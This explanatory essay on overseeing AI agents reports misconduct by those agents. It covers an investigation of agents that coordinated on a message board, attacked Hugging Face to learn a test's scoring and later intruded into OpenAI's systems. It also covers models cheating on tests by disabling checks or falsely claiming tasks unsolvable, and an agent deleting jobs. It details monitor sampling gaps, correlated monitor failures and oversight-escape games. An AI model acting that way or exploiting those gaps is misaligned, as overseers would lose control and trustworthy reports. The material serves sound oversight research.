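The message board was small enough for people to read. At ten seconds each, its roughly 63,000 messages, not counting files, would take one person about 175 hours. Understanding them was much harder. The first message on the main board ended with "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent that wrote it was asking other agents for ideas because it had worked out that its task was impossible, as no other part of the program used, or "consumed", the output of the faulty part. A person could learn this reason only from the agent's transcript. If a reader needed five more minutes to find the context of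 each message, the total would be about 5,400 hours, or 2.7 working years.

The agents wrote such messages for each other, not for the people responsible for overseeing them, and other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. The investigators think this may be because the agents were copies of the same model or similar models and were working on similar tasks.

Until their third visit, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", one of the most important names on the board, referred to a stage in one of the agents' large projects. It was the name of an agent, usually one that had given other agents hundreds of assignments. Having more people read the same messages might not have corrected this mistake.

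Most of the unclear messages made sense once the team could connect them to the transcripts of the agents that had written and read them, but some passages remained unclear. The published report paraphrases many pieces of reasoning because OpenAI limited direct quotation, and it puts angle brackets around parts whose meaning the investigators were unsure of.

### The dispute over access

Other limits came from OpenAI's terms. The company set the period under investigation, which ended on 13 July, and agreed seven questions with the investigators. These terms excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. They also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had blocked access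 to it, even for its own researchers.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from chains of thought, while the private version contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The investigators wrote parts of the report away from OpenAI's offices, so they could not always go back to the transcripts to check a detail. In one case, they could not confirm whether an agent had run a risky experiment that it had apparently agreed to. Someone with the transcript could probably have answered the question quickly, so the problem was lack of access rather than scale or opacity.

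Just before this investigation began, METR set out what a thorough one needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months. In this case, the investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and eventually had nearly complete transcripts for one week of activity, but they didn't have the main model or the training data.

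Some commenters on the report argued that OpenAI had too much control for anyone to call the investigation independent. The company had set the limits, supplied the data and could redact the text, and it would decide whether to invite the same investigators back after another incident. One critic wanted AI companies to give outside investigators the same kind of access and editorial freedom as official transport accident investigators, and wanted the law to require this if necessary. Others pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when the data proved incomplete.

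Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI apart from free use of its models, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. But they acknowledge a conflict, because they knew their work might discourage companies from admitting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They say they still stand by their conclusions.

The terms matter less for establishing what the agents did than for explaining why they did it. The investigators saw unredacted transcripts and could test whether any were missing, so OpenAI would have found it hard to hide what most of the agents did that week. The public has to rely on OpenAI for the causes of the behaviour. The company says it reviewed millions of past runs and found that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during part of the main model's training. The outside team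 did not check this claim. Forlini also notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents.

### How far to trust the findings

The investigation can reasonably count as a success for AI-assisted oversight. Three people produced a detailed history of what more than a thousand agents did, and published it within seven weeks of the attack. They say a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in that time without AI. The fair comparison is with what people could have learned from reading one or two transcripts, and they learned much more than that.

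The same investigators also say they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors their analysis agents made. Some of the findings are much better supported than others. The findings about the size of the message board and the completeness of the transcripts rest on counts and tests that others could repeat.

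Findings that something did not happen are weaker. The search for agents that tried to warn people produced ten possible cases. In three to six of them, an agent did consider sending a warning, but none of those agents sent one. A person can easily check ten cases but can't check the rest of the transcripts for warnings the model missed.

The agents' motives are also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how ExploitGym was scored, rather than to steal answers. An analysis agent examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scoring system and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged scoring to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these judgements closely, and thought the two motives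 were often hard to tell apart.

OpenAI published its own report on the same day and gave the other explanation, that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. Both teams had access to the agents' written reasoning. The disagreement would not have mattered to someone trying to stop the attack, but it affects how to prevent another. Keeping solutions out of reach would help if the agents were looking for answers, but if they were trying to learn how the test was scored, telling them might help more. They believed the scoring system would check how they had reached an answer, but OpenAI ran no such check.

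Removing the impossible tasks would probably help in either case. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test. Such tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board.

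## Using AI to read AI records

Three people could investigate the Hugging Face attack because AI did most of the reading, but they had to find out how reliable it was as they went. Organisations that routinely use AI to read records have time to test it first. Their basic tool is a scanner, a program that checks every transcript for one kind of event and gives a short answer for each, such as "refused" or "did not refuse". Some scanners search for fixed words, while others give the transcript to a language model with written instructions. A monitor is usually built around one or more scanners.

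UK AISI and the company Meridian Labs built a free tool for this, called Inspect Scout. According to AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, it can run scanners on thousands of transcripts in parallel. It includes ready-made scanners, such as one for refusals and one for commands that fail because a tool is missing.

### From a question to a tested scanner

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026) explains how to build a scanner that people can trust. The guide, by researchers at AISI, METR and other organisations, follows one example from start to finish. The researchers had tested AI models on cybersecurity challenges, and the scores were lower than expected. They wanted to know whether the models lacked the ability or something had gone wrong with the test.

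The researchers put 1,247 transcripts from four models into a searchable database, leaving out incomplete runs, and read some by hand. The guide warns that people are often tempted to skip this reading. In several low-scoring runs, the agent had declined key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. This led the researchers to a narrower question that they could answer with a scanner: how often did the models refuse?

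A simple search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many different words. The researchers therefore wrote a rubric, a set of instructions that tells a language model how to classify each transcript. It had four categories:

- no refusal, where the agent earnestly tries to solve the task
- partial refusal, where it refuses at some point but still makes real progress
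- indirect refusal, where it avoids the task without saying so
- critical refusal, where it keeps refusing and never tries.

They tried the rubric on ten transcripts and then on ten more. The scanner's model sometimes started working on the cybersecurity challenge instead of classifying the transcript, so they rewrote the instructions to prevent this.

To validate the scanner, a researcher labelled 400 transcripts by hand. The scanner chose the same one of the four categories for 99% of them. The comparison also revealed a behaviour that the rubric didn't cover. Some models gave up early, claiming that the challenge was unsolvable or that their computing environment was broken. The researchers added this to the definition of indirect refusal and ran the scanner again. They could then repeat the tests in which a model had refused, or study which tasks led to the most refusals.

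The guide recommends asking the scanner to cite the relevant messages, because scanners sometimes report things that are not in the transcript. An "other" category can reveal behaviour that nobody expected. If an organisation changes the model behind a scanner, it should revalidate the whole setup, since two models may apply the same rubric differently.

The 99% figure is encouraging, but refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and only one researcher labelled the transcripts. The team also tested the revised scanner on the same set that had prompted the revision, so the result doesn't show how well the scanner would do on new transcripts. The guide names both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 when it reports the figures, so it's unclear which model achieved them.

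### Precision and recall

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI readers a harder job in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They studied τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. In each of its 50 tasks, the agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up bookings and follows a written policy. Some tasks were faulty. For example, the answer key might require a cancellation that the policy prohibited.

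The researchers gave AI models the transcripts of failed runs, together with the policy and the answer key, and asked whether the agent or the task was at fault. They also checked every task themselves and judged 25 to be faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared with them as follows:

| | People judged faulty | People judged sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 flagged | 24 | 9 | 33 |
| Sonnet 4.5 did not flag | 1 | 16 | 17 |
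| Total | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, so its recall was 96%. Of its 33 flags, 24 were right, so its precision was 73%. GPT-5 had a recall of 92% and a precision of 66%. Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83, compared with 0.998 for the refusal scanner, so a scanner's success on one question doesn't reliably predict its success on another.

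How much each kind of error matters depends on what people want to know. If they are looking for agents that deleted a database, they can check every alarm by hand, so misses are the main concern. If they want to know how common a fault is, false alarms distort the answer too. Counting Sonnet 4.5's flags alone would have put the share of faulty tasks at 66%, while people put it at 50%.

The measured recall of 96% is based on only 25 faulty tasks, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to almost 100%. The base-rate problem applies here too. If only 1% of tasks were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall below 3%.

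Human judgements are an imperfect standard too. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same 50 tasks, and its judgements matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of them. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each group about as often as they agreed with each other, matching Kirgis and colleagues on 40 tasks and the Amazon team on 41. A first set of flags produced by AI models may have influenced the final judgements of Kirgis and colleagues, but the Amazon team's labels came from separate work.

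### What AI readers have found

In their τ-Bench analysis, Kirgis and colleagues measured how reliably 13 models could succeed at the same task five times in a row. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after they removed the faulty tasks. They used another scanner to find cases where a persistent customer persuaded the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same reliability score, but customers persuaded GPT-4 Turbo roughly four times as often, a difference an airline would miss if it compared only the scores.

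AI readers have also found cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe how the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, searched its old test transcripts. They counted cases in which a model succeeded by exploiting a gap in how the test was set up:

| Test | What the model did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | Looked up answers online | 0.3% |
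| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Looked up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Disabled checks in the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version (cybersecurity) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the intended weakness | 4.8% |

These figures are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some cases.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a search in which three AI reviewers received each transcript with a rubric, the original score and information about the intended solution. Each reviewer reported any cheating it found, with the relevant message numbers and a confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a case if the average confidence was at least 5.

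CAISI took several rounds to develop the rubric. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with "overzealous" reviewers, such as ones that flag every internet search. People can dismiss false alarms and tighten the rubric, but they may never learn of a case the reviewers missed. Disagreements between the AI reviewers helped CAISI find unclear rules. The reviewers also became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. AI readers, like people, therefore need an organisation to supply missing context.

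Transcripts published by other evaluators also helped CAISI correct its own methods. CAISI learned from them that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access, while the others ran it without. That difference could have made results hard to compare across evaluators.

### How much AI companies' monitors read

AI companies use similar methods on their own agents. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that an internal monitor has analysed about one million coding-agent tasks and passes suspicious findings to people. Monitoring on this scale is therefore practical, but the total does not measure how many problems the monitor missed.

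More detail is available about Anthropic. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blog, lists how much of the company's internal traffic its monitors read:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
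| Actions with significant effects, from common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Software filters out false positives, leaving about 50 runs a week for researchers to review manually. Even with automatic reading, the monitors examine only a small sample of some kinds of traffic. If the system samples 0.2% of whole runs, a perfect monitor would catch only about one bad run in 500. If it samples individual outputs at the same rate, the monitor has about a 63% chance of reading at least one output from a run of 500, but that output may be harmless.

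According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic of which 0.2% was sampled. A more accurate monitor would have made little difference. Anthropic has said it hopes to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring.

Some activity leaves no record for a monitor to read. In one case Anthropic disclosed, an employee's agent deleted a large number of computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. The employee's AI use was not logged, and staff noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

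### How errors pass through several readers

In a large archive, one agent may summarise the transcripts, another may summarise those summaries, and so on. The Hugging Face analysis agents often worked in several such layers. If there are four layers and each keeps an important finding with a probability of 0.9, the finding reaches the final report with a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 66%. About a third of the important findings would then be missing from the report, however carefully a person reads it.

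An organisation can reduce this loss by using fewer layers, or by having two agents write separate summaries at each one. If the two agents miss findings independently, a layer loses a finding only 1% of the time, and 96% of findings reach the top. But two agents may well overlook the same things. If each misses a share *m* of findings and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then:

probability that both miss = *m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

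If each agent misses 10% of findings (*m* = 0.1), both miss 1% when their errors are independent, but 5.5% when the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, if one agent misses a finding, the other has a 55% chance of missing it too, instead of 10%, and about 80% of findings would reach the top after four layers. The same formula applies to two monitors that read the same transcripts.

There is evidence that AI models share weaknesses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The researchers therefore counted only agreement beyond chance, and took into account whether the models gave the same wrong answer.

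Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. The study compared only models from different developers, so the similarity was not simply the result of a company reusing its own model. Buying a second AI monitor from another company may therefore help less than it seems.

Goel and colleagues also had nine AI models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, which had an answer key, the Llama model scored higher than the smaller Qwen model, with 51% against 41%.

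The study used exam questions rather than transcripts, and its models are now old. It found a correlation but did not establish the cause. An organisation can measure the problem in its own monitors by running two of them on transcripts with known faults and counting the faults that both miss. If they miss nearly the same faults, the money for the second monitor might be better spent on human review.

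### Who checks the reader

If an AI model checks an agent's work, something has to check that model too, and a third model would need checking in turn. Kirgis and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that looking for one specific behaviour in a transcript is far easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that is unreliable as an agent can still be a competent reader. This is a good reason to expect AI readers to be useful, but it doesn't show how accurate a particular one is.

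To check how well an AI reader works, an organisation needs evidence that doesn't come from another AI reader. People can label a sample of transcripts, or plant known faults and count how many the AI reader finds. Ordinary software can confirm some facts, such as whether a file changed. A separate record of the same events can also help, as the message board did in the Hugging Face investigation.

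Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because nobody reads the transcripts that the scanner didn't flag unless they plan to. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling those transcripts too, much as lawyers do in an elusion test. For rare faults, they suggest searching a larger archive with a broader scanner or using artificial examples. But artificial faults may be easier to recognise than real ones, and a recall of 95% on them is little evidence that the scanner would catch faults the staff hadn't thought of.

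Someone also has to make sure the automatic check is running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the company's contractors. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so those cases never reached a reviewer.

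Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could later search them with an AI model. The model flagged 62 that did not come from deliberate safety tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse. A company could notice a monitoring failure within a day by regularly sending a harmless test message that should always raise an alarm.

Validation also depends on people understanding the transcripts they label. If the retailer wants a scanner for agents that switch off checks, its staff can easily label examples, because they know what a disabled check looks like. They can't label examples for a scanner that decides whether changes like the one from 0.70 to 0.62 are sound. A language model's answer might well be right, but they would have no reliable labels to compare it with. AI readers can apply human judgement to far more transcripts than people could read, but people can't validate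 them this way on kinds of transcripts they can't judge themselves.

### When the overseen system is more capable

The problem becomes more serious if agents are more capable than the models that check them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this with games in which one model tried to get past another that was overseeing it. They expressed ability in Elo points, the rating system used in chess. A player rated *d* points below an opponent should win with this probability:

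1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

At a difference of 400 points, the weaker player should win about 9% of the time. But a model's skill at a particular game may rise faster or more slowly than its general ability, so the researchers measured the two separately. From the results, they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
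|---|---|
| Judging a debate between two models | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw in code | 10.0% |
| Preventing an AI system's escape in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Success became even less likely when the overseen model was stronger. The debate result is also low, since a judge choosing at random would be right half the time.

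These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. A chain can help, but every step has to succeed. If a game gave neither side an advantage at equal ability, overseeing a model 400 points ahead would succeed 9% of the time in one step but only 6% in two steps of 200 points. If the game gave the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step would succeed 50% of the time and two steps 58%.

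These percentages do not predict results for ordinary transcript reading. The games were simple, and the researchers instructed the models to try to defeat their overseers, whereas an agent that fixes a sales report usually has no reason to mislead anyone.

The type of task also matters a great deal. In three of the four games, all but the one about code, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the model it was overseeing. People who design scanners can therefore try to choose questions that favour the scanner's model. A scanner could check whether an agent changed its own permissions even if the agent were much more capable than the scanner's model, but judging whether the agent's new software design was wise might require nearly as much ability as producing it.

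### The case for delegating the reading

The main advantage of AI readers is that they can examine everything an organisation has recorded. Suppose the retailer's staff recognise 95% of the faults in the transcripts they read, while a scanner recognises only 70%. The staff can read 240 of the week's 35,000 transcripts, so they would find about 0.65% of all the faults. The scanner would find 70% because it can read every transcript.

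Having an AI model read the transcripts would also cost much less. People would need about 5,800 hours to read them at ten minutes each, which would cost roughly $290,000 at $50 an hour. The transcripts contain about 112 million tokens, which an AI model would process for $560 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. If each transcript contained a million tokens, a single pass would cost $175,000, and running a scanner several times to improve its rubric could become unaffordable. Kirgis and colleagues suggest refining the rubric on a small set of transcripts, so that the model reads the full set only a few times.

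Using a simple check to decide which cases need a detailed one saves computation. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic used this method to reduce the extra computation for its real-time safety filters from 23% to about 1%. But any case the simple check misses never reaches the detailed one, so the simple check should err toward flagging too many cases.

An AI scanner that starts fresh with each transcript treats the ten-thousandth like the first, which people can't do because they get bored and tired. However, language models often miss details in the middle of a long transcript. The guide recommends splitting long transcripts into parts, although this can separate an action from the instruction that explains it. According to Dubois and colleagues, it is still an open question how quickly accuracy falls with length.

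Finally, people can measure an AI reader's errors more easily than a human reader's. They can test the AI on the same 400 labelled transcripts after every change to see whether it has improved, while a person would remember the answers. When staff think of a new question, they can also run a scanner for it over the whole archive, as CAISI did when it searched old tests for cheating.

These are strong reasons to delegate most of the reading, provided people keep testing the results. An unvalidated scanner may still be better than leaving 99% of transcripts unread, but an organisation could easily trust it too much when it raises no alarms.

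### What people still have to do

People still have to choose what to look for. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the organisations using an agent know best which mistakes they can tolerate, since this depends on their customers, industry and legal duties. Staff also have to read some transcripts in full before they write a rubric, or they will look only for problems they already expect.

The retailer's team might spend ten of its 40 weekly hours labelling 60 transcripts to test its scanners, and 20 hours checking 240 alarms at five minutes each. In another five hours, it could read 30 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts. Thirty are too few to find a rare fault, but they might show that the agents have started using a new tool or a shorthand that the rubric doesn't cover. The team would use the last five hours to act on what it found.

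*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) proposes a similar division of work, in which people focus on decisions, "which are rare", rather than on the many changes. Agents make proposals, and accountable people make the final decision on anything that alters an earlier one. This works only if the software correctly identifies which changes involve a decision. The agent that switched off the duplicate check may have treated that as a minor technical step. A scanner can flag the step to the retailer, but an employee must decide whether it was acceptable and have the authority to turn the check back on and cancel the duplicate orders.

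## Checking results without reading how they were made

Perhaps people don't need to read most records. Programmers write code in languages such as C, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions. Almost nobody reads those instructions, yet banks and airlines depend on them. Chan and colleagues apply this analogy to AI research, since higher-level languages let developers write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended. If the retailer can check that the sales report arrives on time with the right figures, it may not need to know how the agent fixed the report.

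### Why people trust compilers

A published standard defines what each statement in C means, so engineers can usually agree on whether a compiler has made a mistake. A given compiler also produces the same machine code every time from the same program and settings. Because millions of programmers use the same few compilers, someone has usually found and reported a serious fault before it affects a new project.

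In 2011, Xuejun Yang and coauthors tested C compilers on randomly generated programs and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning. CompCert was the most reliable. Its developers had proved mathematically that most of it translates programs correctly. The researchers tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in the parts that the proof covered.

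Agent work has few of these advantages. The request "Find out why the report is late, and fix it" doesn't specify which other jobs the agent may move. Two runs of the same request may produce different changes. Developers also replace the models behind agents every few months, so a year of good results may be weak evidence of how well the current one works. Only the retailer uses its new schedule, so no other customer will find the schedule's faults.

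An agent can also do harm that doesn't show in its result. In the ExploitGym test, a correct answer would not have shown whether the agent had attacked Hugging Face to get it. Checking results alone is therefore safe only if people also limit what the agent can do while it works.

### How a computer checks a proof

CompCert's record suggests that a proof can partly replace long experience. Mathematicians can now have a computer check proofs written in Lean, a programming language for mathematical statements and arguments. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check every proof. Each step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. The AI model that wrote the proof can be unreliable, because the kernel should reject any wrong step.

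Checking results without reading how they were made saves a lot of time. Anthropic's Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that runs to 13 million lines. At one second per line, a person would need about 3,600 hours to read it.

People still have to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A Lean version about "natural numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so any attempt to prove it will fail.

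A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify. The statement would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

The amount of reading varies enormously. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) describe one major result with a statement only nine lines long. Xena gives two much longer examples:

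| Theorem or conjecture | What people have to read |
|---|---|
| A region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros | 9 lines, using a definition from Lean's standard library |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines |

Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked certain definitions in the classification. The best evidence that these definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. This is reasonable evidence, but much weaker than the kernel's check of the proof.

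The kernel can also contain mistakes. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, and an independent checker accepted it because of an unrelated bug. De Moura (2026) reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour of the bug report.

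Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) questioned the value of independent checkers because its author knew of no case where one had caught an error the kernel missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that a search for bugs with an OpenAI system had found more mistakes in the kernel, and that the independent checker caught all of them. Although these mistakes were found by a deliberate search, they show that a second checker can help.

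Lean now also includes a checker with its own proof of consistency. Mathematicians used this checker in November 2026 on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, warns that the compiler used to build it might still contain bugs, so Lean comes with a second version of the checker, written in another programming language. People still have to trust some software, but it is small and many experts can test it.

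### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful chatbot service. The release shows how much machine checking can reduce the need for experts to read the work.

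According to Xena, about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) gives OpenAI's count as 300 main results among the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals, or about 42%. Xena later counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, the code for a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, proves only a corollary.

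That leaves about 250 main theorems with a formal statement for people to compare with the paper. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Xena reported that these checks were still incomplete for many papers, but saw no reason to expect them to fail.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code. If OpenAI had tried to formalize the faulty argument in Lean, Lean's kernel would have rejected it.

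Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors found within a day. Leech and colleagues report that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Errors can also spread when papers depend on one another. The release's 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole argument would have an 86% chance.

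Roughly 400 manuscripts had no Lean code. If a referee needed 40 hours for each, checking them would take 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation are committing $15 million in funding and resources to an effort that will pay mathematicians to evaluate such work.

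Human mathematicians make mistakes too. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives error rates for preprints, which are papers posted before formal review. About 6% of 656 preprints from before August 2026 had an error that meant reworking a central claim, compared with 1.5% of 137 from August and September. The second figure is only two papers, so the drop may be partly chance, but many mathematicians now have an AI model check their drafts before posting them.

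A manuscript's Lean code may be complete and still not confirm the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, show this with a short proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The written proof wrongly factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked an AI model to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

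Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. At one point, the Lean code proves a weaker bound than the paper does. The theorem is still correct, and they don't say that the paper's argument is wrong. But anyone who wants to reuse an intermediate result from the paper has to check whether the Lean code proves that version.

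The Lean code may also cover less than the papers do. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which concerns spaces that resemble a four-dimensional sphere. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers describe infinitely many counterexamples.

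### Whether a proof nobody can survey gives knowledge

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. They used a computer to check more than 1,800 cases, which took over a thousand hours. In 1979, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko asked whether people can know a theorem if nobody can read its proof.

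Tymoczko argued that a traditional proof is surveyable, meaning a mathematician can read it through and check it. No one could do that with the computer's part of this proof, so accepting the theorem also meant accepting evidence that the machine had worked properly. In this respect, the theorem resembled an experimental finding. He compared this to an imaginary community of mathematicians who trust a brilliant colleague called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof.

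Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken used a new method of checking but did not change what a proof is.

Lean supports Teller's view, at least on correctness. If a Lean proof passes, people don't have to trust the model that wrote it, because a separate program has checked every step. They still depend on evidence that the checker and the computer work, as Tymoczko said, but they can repeat the check with other programs and machines. The retailer's employee has no such check for the change from 0.70 to 0.62, so accepting it is much closer to accepting a result because "Simon says".

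A correct proof may still teach people very little. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says there is little doubt about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, even though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible". Mathematicians need to understand a proof to generalise it and find connections to other problems. A company could safely use a result that its staff don't understand, but the staff would find it hard to decide what the AI should work on next.

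### Settling a long computation through a dispute

For results without a formal proof, a judge with little time can sometimes let two stronger parties argue. Suppose that one AI system reports that eight orders cost €52 in total, and a second system disagrees. An employee has time to open only one order. The employee asks the first system to split its total into two parts, and the second system to choose the part it thinks is wrong. They repeat this until a single order remains:

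| Round | First system's figures | Part the second system disputes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orders 1–4: €24; orders 5–8: €28 | Orders 5–8 |
| 2 | Orders 5–6: €11; orders 7–8: €17 | Orders 7–8 |
| 3 | Order 7: €9; order 8: €8 | Order 7 |

The employee opens order 7 and finds that it cost €7, so the first system was wrong. In each round, the employee only had to check that the two parts added up to the disputed figure. If a total is wrong, at least one of its parts must be wrong too, so a second system that knows the true figures can always find the error. If the total had been right, the second system would have ended up disputing an order that was correct.

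A million orders would take 20 rounds, because each round halves the number in dispute. The same method works for a long calculation if the two systems compare their intermediate results halfway through. But at least one system has to report the correct result. If both make the same mistake, as similar AI monitors may do, the employee has no dispute to settle.

Computer scientists call these methods interactive proofs, because a judge with limited time questions a more powerful party instead of repeating its work. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between AI systems as a way to supervise them. In their analysis, a judge who sees one argument can settle questions in a class called NP, where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two debaters who argue perfectly, the same judge can settle any question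 in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the calculation takes an extremely long time.

They also ran a small experiment in which a program had to recognise a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing them. In a 2024 study, Akbir Khan and coauthors had people judge debates about stories they had not read. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine, so they could easily check some of the evidence.

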